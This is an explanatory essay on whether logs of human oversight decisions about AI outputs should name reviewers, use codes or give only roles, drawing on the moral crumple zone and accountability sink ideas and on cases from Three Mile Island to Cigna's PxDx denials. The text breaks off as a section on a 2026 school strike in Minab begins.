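# Naming people or roles in records of AI oversight decisions

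## What does a record of an AI oversight decision contain?

An AI oversight decision is a person's choice to approve, change, override, stop, escalate or let pass something that an AI system has done or proposes to do. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-drafted report and a support worker letting through a refund that an AI agent has proposed. People who make these decisions in their daily work are reviewers, and the record their organisation keeps of these decisions is an intervention log.

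A log entry can identify the reviewer by name, code or role, or not at all. A name helps the organisation find a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. It also lets anyone who reads the log blame that person, who may be a junior employee with little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

### Which choices count

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes where necessary. The person may also decide to do nothing, which is harder to record. An override leaves a trace because the output changes, but a reviewer who studies a proposal and lets it run can leave the same trace as one who never looked at it.

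Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose an open standard for recording work that people and AI agents share. It records approval, rejection, override, abstention and escalation as separate events, so readers can tell a reviewer who chose not to decide from a timeout. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, treats an unavailable reviewer as a failure that needs its own rule, such as a second approver or a safe fallback.

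*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers the most detailed format. Every record must state whether a human override occurred, and "override" includes a plain approval. If no override occurred, the record of an automated decision doesn't have to include a reviewer or a reason, and it must not include an override time. An action that someone watched and silently let through can therefore look like one that nobody watched.

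Oversight also happens beyond the individual case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which a developer notices a model drifting over many cases and retrains it, and from the work of compliance officers. All of these people make oversight decisions, but the question of whether to name them matters most for the reviewer who handles one case after another.

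### The fields of an entry

In an invented example, a bank runs an AI agent that monitors payments and proposes freezing accounts when the activity resembles fraud. One reviewer, Joan Pritchard, handles 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 96 seconds for each if she takes no break. At 14:37 she opens the 212th proposal of the day. The agent has flagged three large transfers from new payers, and she approves the freeze. The money turns out to have come from relatives to help pay for a funeral. The customer had told the branch to expect it, but Pritchard's screen did not show the branch's note.

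The simplest field is the time, and recording two times is better than recording one. Solozobov includes the interval between the system's output and the human's action. For Pritchard that interval is 96 seconds, so she spent at most that long considering the case and may have spent less.

The record also identifies the system version. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a planned question, for departments that automate decisions, on whether the audit trail identifies precisely which version supported each decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, investigators need the model version, prompt templates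 and settings in use when the assistant gave the advice. In many organisations, these details are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

The entry needs both the AI's proposal and the reviewer's decision. When they differ, CHAP stores the exact change and marks whether the reviewer kept the AI's goal but improved the execution, or replaced the decision altogether. These two cases call for different repairs to the system.

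What the reviewer saw is distinct from what the system knew, and it is easy to leave out of the record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lists "information presented" among the contents of a human decision record, but Solozobov's override record has no such field. In the bank's case, this may be the most important field, because it would show that Pritchard was shown the three transfers but not the branch's note. Still, no log format can reveal whether a person approved without reading, as Shahid and colleagues concede about their own protocol.

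Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record should also show whether somebody had the authority to stop an action and enough time to do so. An investigator needs both facts to determine whether a human was able to intervene, but an ordinary log shows only that the action ran and when. Tamper-proofing can't add facts that the log never recorded. Janssen argues from definitions and has yet to report results from the planned experiment with expert panels, but it's hard to see how the argument could be wrong for a case like Pritchard's. Her record would need to show whether she could reject a freeze on her own or needed a supervisor's signature.

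A record also contains the reason for the decision. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, as well as the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. The second requirement matters because Pritchard approved the wrong freeze, so a log of overrides alone would contain nothing about it. A reason can be two words or a short argument. The sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) splits one review of an equipment fault into three steps: the reviewer rejects a piece of evidence because it excludes the equipment's serial number, adds the fact that a new sensor did not fix the fault, and then authorises a different diagnosis. Each step has its own reason, so a later reader can dispute one without disputing the others.

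Here is the bank's entry, with the last field filled in two ways.

| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Proposal opened | 14:37:36 |
| Decision made | 14:39:12 |
| System version | Freeze agent 4.2 |
| AI's proposal | Freeze the account; fraud score 0.91 |
| Shown to reviewer | Score, three incoming transfers, payers' names |
| Reviewer's authority | May approve or reject alone |
| Decision | Approved unchanged |
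| Reason | "Fits fraud pattern" |
| Reviewer, in a **named record** | Joan Pritchard, fraud analyst |
| Reviewer, in a **role-only record** | Fraud analyst |

A named record shows the reviewer's name to everyone who can read the entry. A role-only record gives a job or team and keeps no link to a person. Neither shows that a decision was, for example, the reviewer's 212th of the shift. A reader could work that out by counting the log entries under the reviewer's name, but would also need the staff rota if the log gave only roles.

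Few logs hold all of this today. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied, the links between systems and the human's part in one record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that the usual logs cover inputs, outputs and errors but miss the moments when authority passes from one party to another or somebody takes ownership of the final decision. An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should help. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft makes human intervention one of three triggers for logging, alongside routine operation and automated monitoring. But Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the standard nor its European counterpart was final as of June 2026.

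### Ways to record identity

Name and role are the two ends of a range of options. The table shows how Pritchard's entry would look under each of the main ones.

| Identity field | What a reader sees | Can the reader link her 300 decisions? | Can anyone recover her name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Joan Pritchard | Yes | Every reader has it |
| Coded identity | R-0417 | Yes | Whoever holds the list of codes, if the bank keeps one |
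| Sealed identity | A locked field | Only if a code accompanies it | Yes, on grounds stated in advance |
| Role | Fraud analyst | No | Not from the log itself |
| Committee | Freeze panel, approved 2 to 1 | No, only the panel's | Only if the entry lists the members |
| Nothing | Blank | No | Not from the log itself |

A coded identity is a stable code that stands for one reviewer. Solozobov makes this code the default and pairs it with the reviewer's role and level of authority. A sealed identity is the reviewer's name, which the organisation encrypts or keeps apart from the log. The two combine well, with the code in the log entry and the name sealed.

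Recording a person's role instead of their name protects them less than it seems to. If the rota shows only one fraud analyst on duty at 14:39, anyone with access to it can work out who "fraud analyst" refers to.

When a committee makes the decision, the entry can contain each member's vote or only the result. CHAP allows several voting rules, including a quorum, unanimity and a weighted vote with a veto. "The panel approved" means something different under each, so the entry should at least include the voting rule used.

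Some designs require more identification as the stakes rise. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires no human for harmless look-ups, an analyst's countersignature for medium-impact steps, and "explicit, named approval" with a recorded justification for actions that are severe or hard to reverse. An account freeze that leaves a customer unable to pay for a funeral would presumably need named approval, which is a problem for a bank that processes 300 freezes a day per reviewer.

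The identity field can also mislead. Anthropic lets organisations export a log of what its agent product Cowork does on their employees' computers. The log records each decision about whether the agent may use a tool as an acceptance or a rejection, along with its source. The user may have decided on the spot or given standing permission earlier, or the configuration may have determined the outcome without any human choice. Every event includes the user's email address, so a reader who skips the source would credit the user with decisions that came from the configuration.

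### Who reads the log

Pritchard's supervisor might open the log to check the quality or speed of her work. The bank's safety team is more interested in the agent than in her, because the agent needs fixing if reviewers keep rejecting freezes on accounts with recent family transfers. A regulator will want evidence that the oversight was real. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities request a high-risk system's automatic logs from its provider, but only from December 2027.

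A court reads the entry to settle a dispute, often years later. The customer wants to know why the account was frozen and how to contest it, but may not care who froze it. Members of the public would normally see only a summary, unless the case reaches the press.

Ojewale and colleagues also suggest logging every export from an audit trail, so that the organisation knows who inspected which evidence and when. This gives reviewers named in the trail some protection against idle or hostile searching.

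### Recording, showing and using an identity

People arguing about "named logs" often conflate three choices: whether the log records an identity, who the organisation shows it to, and what anyone may use it for.

The Cowork log illustrates the difference between recording names and showing them. The export includes email addresses whatever content setting an administrator picks, and Anthropic advises customers who are uneasy about this to filter the addresses in their own systems. An administrator who deletes the addresses before storage keeps no record of the names, while one who stores them and masks them on the dashboard only restricts their display and can lift the mask later.

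The third choice is what the log may be used for. A use limit might let the bank use the log to improve the agent or train staff, but not to discipline them. Many useful purposes don't require names. Shahid and colleagues suggest grouping overrides by model version, type of task and reviewer's role to find unclear policies and weak prompts. The ICO's guidance also calls for a way to re-examine decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". The bank can use a code to link that reviewer's decisions, but needs a name to discipline them.

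The bank could record Pritchard's name, show supervisors only her code, let investigators see the name after a serious error, and bar the use of her decision times in her appraisal. A record that shows her name to every reader rules out most of this arrangement. So does a record that gives only her role, because investigators couldn't identify her from it. The bank can later restrict access to a name it has stored, but it can't restore a link it never kept. However, a limit on how the record is used is only a promise, and the bank's next management may change it.

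### Accountability, blame and legal liability

Accountability means having to explain a decision to somebody who is entitled to ask. Ojewale and colleagues say it includes identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions and justifications traceable. An actor can be identifiable without being named to every reader. The record can keep the name sealed, or it can give only a role if whoever runs the fraud department, not the analyst on shift, has to explain the decision.

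Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves censure. Pritchard could fully account for her 96 seconds and not be blamed. She could also be blamed without a hearing, because hers is the only human name in the entry. The log isn't enough to determine which outcome is fair, since audit trails, as Ojewale and colleagues note, establish the order of events but not their causes. Somebody else decided how many cases were in her queue.

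Legal liability is an obligation that a court or tribunal can enforce, such as a duty to pay compensation, and it often falls on the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. The customer didn't need to identify an employee at fault. The bank's customer would likewise seek any compensation first from the bank, whichever of the two records the bank had kept.

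## Why does blame settle on the reviewer?

A manager or journalist trying to find out who froze the grieving customer's account would find only Pritchard's name in the log. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used accidents in nuclear power and aviation to explain why people in this position take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has limited control over an automated system but bears most of the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, whether or not anyone intended this. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

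One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they inferred its level from a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

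Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline that blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

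In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling it. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. French investigators described the crew's mistakes alongside the frozen sensors, the confusing feedback and the training. American news coverage led with the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

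Elish traces the blame placed on pilots partly to aviation rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot can therefore hand over a bewildering emergency without having malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame. A company does something similar when its AI policy gives the reviewer "final authority" over proposals that arrive every 96 seconds.

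Blame doesn't always settle on the operator of an automated system. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and plaintiffs and journalists blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians could also notice the malfunction only through patients' complaints of pain. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident makes news quickly and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. An AI reviewer almost always meets the second condition, because the job is meant to provide that chance.

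Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability.

### How a log entry can produce the effect

In the invented example, several people made choices that led to the bank's wrong freeze. The table lists some of them and shows what a reader of the log would learn about each.

| Choice | Who made it | What the log entry contains |
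|---|---|---|
| Release a version that handles family transfers badly | Engineering team | A version number |
| Propose a freeze whenever the fraud score passes 0.85 | Head of fraud | The score, but not the threshold |
| Leave branch notes off the review screen | Product designer | A list of what the screen showed |
| Expect 300 reviews per shift | Operations manager | Nothing |
| Leave two analyst posts unfilled | Finance director | Nothing |
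| Approve this freeze | Joan Pritchard | Her name, and the time to the second |

Pritchard's choice came last, so an investigator who works backwards from the harm reaches her first and has already found a person who could have prevented it. Her choice is also the only one with a signature. To learn who set the quota, the investigator has to know that there was a quota and ask for a different document, which may not exist.

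Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know how something ended overestimate how easy it was to foresee. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a shift of 300 contains about six wrong ones, and nothing on the screen marks them. An investigator who opens entry 212 already knows that it was one of the six. The payers' names, one of which matches the customer's surname, now look like an obvious warning, and the reason Pritchard typed, "Fits fraud pattern", looks careless.

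*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer with the same workload, who approves account freezes at a rate of 300 proposals a day. It treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and proposes fixing the earlier step where the system formed its grounds for a freeze. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's reviewer and the party the agent acts for, so a reviewer in Pritchard's position can't know how a judge would treat her signature.

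Removing her name from the entry would protect her from some of this, but it would not add the missing choices. It could also leave the bank with an accountability sink, where no identifiable person has to answer for the freeze.

### The RaDonda Vaught case

A criminal case in Tennessee depended on a similar entry. The log of an automated medicine cabinet, which did not use AI, recorded a particular nurse overriding one of the cabinet's restrictions.

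On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught was the "help-all" nurse, who assists colleagues as needed, in the neurological intensive care unit at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. A 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, was recovering from a brain bleed and needed a scan, but she was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. According to the federal hospital regulator's inspection report, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the order entered the system at 2:47 p.m. and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49. At 2:59 Vaught instead took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

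KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* explains the mix-up. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet's search, not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. When Versed didn't appear, she used an override, which gave her access to many more medicines, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium. (She later testified that she would have typed the whole word, but she accepted the nursing board's finding that she typed at least those two letters.)

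Vaught didn't read the name on the vial. She injected Murphey and left because, she said, another nurse had told her Murphey didn't need monitoring. Staff later found Murphey unresponsive, and she died the next day.

The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement with the family that barred them from discussing the death in public. It didn't report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. An anonymous tip revealed the error months later. The state health department closed its first complaint against Vaught in October 2018, after deciding it didn't merit further action. Federal inspectors visited the hospital over the following weeks. In December the department reopened the case on the same facts, and state investigators began a criminal inquiry.

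The prosecution had substantial reasons to blame Vaught. Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder, so she had to prepare the drug in a way that Versed never requires. *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury* (Loller, 2022) reported that witnesses also testified that she missed a red warning on the top of the vial and didn't stay to watch for a bad reaction. Prosecutors treated the override as reckless because there was no emergency, and one compared her to someone driving with her eyes closed. They also quoted her telling an investigator, "I definitely should have paid more attention."

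On 25 March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. It acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide, according to Michigan Public's *Former nurse found guilty in accidental injection death of 75-year-old patient* (2022). She faced up to eight years in prison. In May the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction, as KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reported. The nursing board had already revoked her licence and fined her $3,000.

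The cabinet's log entry, as the inspectors summarised it, accurately recorded the time, the drug, the amount, the cabinet's location and the use of the override. But the entry alone couldn't show whether the override was unusual. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day and couldn't even get a bag of fluids without one. She said an upgrade to the hospital's records system was causing delays at the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to work around the delays.

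A former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, confirmed that all the nurses were having delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them. The hospital's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, replied that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. A count of overrides across the unit that month, which the cabinets presumably recorded, would have largely settled the matter. But Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

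The entry also left out the hospital's policies. Federal inspectors found that neither the policy on high-risk drugs nor the one on giving medicines explained how staff should monitor patients afterwards. After the death, the hospital removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override. After the inspection, it defined the duties of help-all nurses and rewrote its monitoring rules, while stating that none of this was an admission. These changes show that the hospital controlled things Vaught didn't, though they don't prove that the old arrangements caused the death.

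Bosen gave a fuller account of the cabinet in May 2022, after the verdict but before sentencing, in a letter supporting Vaught. He wrote that limits programmed into the override function could lead a nurse to choose the wrong drug through confirmation bias (seeing the drug one expects to see). Vaught asked for her licence case to go back to the nursing board so it could consider the letter. A lower court refused, and in March 2025 the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the loss of her licence in *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*.

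The strongest support for Elish's thesis came from a prosecution witness. Ramona Smith, a state investigator, testified that her inquiry covered only Vaught's error and not the actions of the hospital or its other staff. She also read out a summary of a meeting held shortly before prosecutors filed charges. According to the summary, the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department didn't discipline the hospital, because its lawyer said this would require gross negligence.

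### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Federal crash investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car was driving itself.

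Within days, television stations were repeating footage from a camera that faced the driver and showed her looking down just before the impact. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, two months before federal investigators published their preliminary findings. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that the car's manufacturer, the software's developer and the state that had permitted the tests all escaped responsibility. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

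She may well have deserved some of the blame, because police believed she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But the footage had the same limits as the bank's log. The camera recorded in detail what she did in the last few seconds, but there was no comparable footage of the decision to disable the brakes.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

In real accidents, it is hard to separate what the operator did from what people tend to think of operators. Experiments can hold the operator's conduct constant and vary something else.

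Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge fictional crashes. In each one, a car killed a pedestrian while either a human or a machine was driving and the other could intervene. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone had erred. Pritchard's freeze also involved two errors, since the agent made a bad proposal and she failed to stop it. The result suggests that people would blame the agent less than if it had frozen the account alone.

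Reviewers can also be blamed more when the log shows that they disagreed with an AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 people a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, information that a log entry for a single case would usually lack. They responded individually to short descriptions, whereas a real jury would hear from expert witnesses and deliberate.

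Reviewers' own sense of responsibility can differ from what others assign to them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they were morally responsible.

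Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six actions, so even one real alternative seems to have been enough to preserve them. The single-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI always left the correct action available. They could reject that action but rarely did, and rejecting it could not have saved the drone.

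The participants with one option felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues measured only what the overseers felt, and the drone was imaginary, so the experiment can't show whom outsiders would have blamed. It does point to a gap in ordinary logs, where "Approved" looks the same whether approval was the only useful button on the screen or the reviewer had five alternatives.

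### Responsibility assigned in advance

Organisations can put users in a moral crumple zone before anything has gone wrong. Choroszewicz spent two and a half years observing AI projects in two Finnish organisations and studied three cases of generative AI tools of the same kind as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which public-sector workers were trying out in administrative and frontline jobs. She identified five mechanisms that left users carrying the burden:

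1. The organisations assumed that a human would oversee the tool and be liable for the result.
2. The tools were immature, but their promoters presented them as "sparring buddies" for the people using them.
3. Users had to learn by trial and error what the tools could do.
4. Users could find out little about how developers had built the tools.
5. The tools made mistakes that looked persuasive, so users had to stay constantly vigilant.

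The first mechanism resembles the aviation rule that makes the pilot responsible whatever the computer does. The fourth makes it hard for users to object, because they can't show that the tool's design caused a mistake if they don't know the design. Choroszewicz concludes that this arrangement tends to shield the tools from wider scrutiny. Two organisations are too few to tell how widespread the pattern is, but the study shows that it can arise in ordinary office work, without a crash or news coverage.

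### When the reviewer is at fault

Some reviewers deserve blame. Suppose one of Pritchard's colleagues gets 40 proposals per shift and can see every branch note, but approves each freeze after four seconds and spends the rest of the day on his phone. A customer who loses access to her money because of him has a fair complaint against him personally. If he could escape any consequence by citing Elish's paper, the idea of a moral crumple zone would have become an excuse.

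*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the nearest human operator is often not the most culpable person. It proposes asking in each case whether the person could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. If the answer to either question is no, it would be unfair to hold them morally responsible.

Pritchard's colleague could have acted differently and had all the information he needed. Pritchard could have rejected the freeze, but she lacked the one fact that would have given her a reason to. The driver in Tempe could have watched the road, although research on automation suggests that people are bad at staying alert for rare emergencies. Vaught is harder to judge. The cabinet's design helps explain why she took out the wrong vial, but it does much less to explain why she didn't read the label, which was in her hand and had the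 information she needed.

Not everyone blames the person closest to the harm. Hundreds of people, many of them nurses, protested outside the courthouse at Vaught's sentencing, and several told reporters that the same thing could have happened to them. They had an obvious reason to sympathise, so they don't represent the public. But they also knew what work on a busy ward was like, and someone reading a log entry lacks that kind of knowledge.

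Both sides in the Vaught case could be right about the facts they stressed. Vaught was careless with a dangerous drug, and the hospital let nurses obtain that drug without a pharmacist's check and had no written procedure for monitoring patients who received it. Her carelessness doesn't make the hospital any less responsible, because blame isn't a fixed amount that they have to divide. If investigators examine only the person who signed the entry, they won't find out what the others did.

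## What is lost when a record names only a role?

Suppose the bank wants to spare its staff what happened to Vaught, so it removes every name from the log. The entry for the freeze on the grieving customer's account now lists only "fraud analyst", and twelve analysts were on shift that afternoon. Newspapers can't name Pritchard in a headline, but the bank can't ask her why the matching surname didn't make her hesitate. It also can't tell her that the freeze was a mistake, so she will probably approve the next one like it. Her eleven colleagues can't show that they weren't the ones who approved this freeze. The entry would also look the same if an analyst had frozen the account to spite an ex-husband.

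### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that it is difficult to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions, because many officials contribute to them in many ways. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson thought the two usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility puts the burden on the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. Rules that make a named senior manager answer for a department rest on the same idea. Collective responsibility puts the burden on the whole group, including anyone who objected. Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. He later applied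 the problem to complex organisations in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

Under these criteria, Pritchard, who couldn't see the branch's note, is less to blame than the product designer who left such notes off the screen and may have known what analysts would miss. But an investigator can apply the test of knowledge only to a person, not to a role such as "fraud analyst". The investigator has to ask Pritchard what she understood at 14:39, and ask the designer what he expected her to see.

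Courts need this kind of detail too. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which families allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Killoran and Park point out that courts ask which people made which decisions and under what obligations, not whether an AI is responsible. An insurer whose log contained only "clinical reviewer" would struggle to identify those people.

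### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the former Bank of England economist Dan Davies describes how organisations come to make decisions that nobody has to answer for. For example, a passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate attendant, but he can't change the policy he is applying, and she can't reach whoever wrote it. Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink, because complaints go into it and never reach anyone who could act on them. Nobody is blamed, unlike in a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on the wrong person.

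A role-only record can leave the bank's customer with nobody to ask about the freeze, even if everyone involved tells the truth. When she complains, the complaints team looks up the entry and tells her that a fraud analyst approved it. The head of fraud explains that analysts have final authority over each case. Each of the twelve analysts can reply that it was probably somebody else. The company that supplied the agent points to its contract, under which a human makes the decision.

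Adding a name doesn't always fix this. The gate attendant may well wear a name badge, but the name doesn't help the passenger. Naming a person helps if that person made the decision or can lead an investigator to whoever did.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna put doctors' names on its refusals. In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of its medical directors, signed the refusal letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

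She used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had a list of the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a medical director signed off a whole batch without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said fifty denials took ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Matching codes against a list is far simpler than modern AI, but the doctors were in much the same position as a reviewer like Pritchard, approving decisions that a computer had proposed.

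Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. ProPublica published three doctors' totals for two months in early 2022.

| Medical director | PxDx denials in two months |
|---|---|
| Cheryl Dopke | 121,000 |
| Richard Capek | More than 80,000 |
| Paul Rossi | More than 63,000 |

None of the three responded to ProPublica. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna also disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

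Dopke's total is damning even without the disputed figure. If she had worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in January and February 2022 and done nothing but PxDx denials, she would have had less than ten seconds per denial.

The company's overall total wouldn't have revealed this. If 500 doctors had shared 300,000 denials equally, each would have handled about 15 per working day, which leaves time to read the files. But the scorecards showed that three people had handled more than 264,000.

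### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal courts in California and Connecticut. Their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the California case, Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because doctors used the system to deny claims.

The judge rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". However, he was ruling only on whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true.

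He also threw out much of the case. Three of the six patients lost their claims about the use of PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that the system hadn't handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that the company had no such letters for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. This dispute was about which process was used, not which doctor made the decision, but it shows that a patient's case can depend on records that only the company controls.

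In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Another patient left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), so two remain. Later that month, both sides proposed a new timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that would give the patients until 29 October to file their argument for representing everyone affected. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. As of the August filings, it had not decided whether PxDx broke the law.

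### Did the figures expose the doctors or the company?

They exposed both. The three doctors' names appeared in a national news story beside numbers that are hard to defend. Calling the doctors scapegoats would be too generous, because unlike Pritchard they were senior professionals, and if the former employees are right, they signed medical judgements they hadn't made.

But they hadn't designed PxDx. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, had developed it with his team. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that the system had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars. Reporters also found a presentation from 2014, when Cigna was deciding whether to add a nerve test to the list. Officials estimated that this would turn down 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying and save $2.4 million, and they added it. A reader who saw only the scorecards would not have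 learned about Muney or the nerve test.

The scorecards did show that the company was tracking its doctors' output every month, so it would have had trouble blaming the denials on a few careless employees. The patients' lawyers also targeted the company. Their complaint named two Cigna companies and no doctors, though it left room for up to 50 unidentified defendants.

Most of this would still have come out even if the spreadsheet had listed Doctors A, B and C instead of their names. The names let reporters connect van Terheyden's letter to Dopke's total, though a code printed on the letter would have done the same. They also let reporters ask the doctors for their side of the story.

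### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

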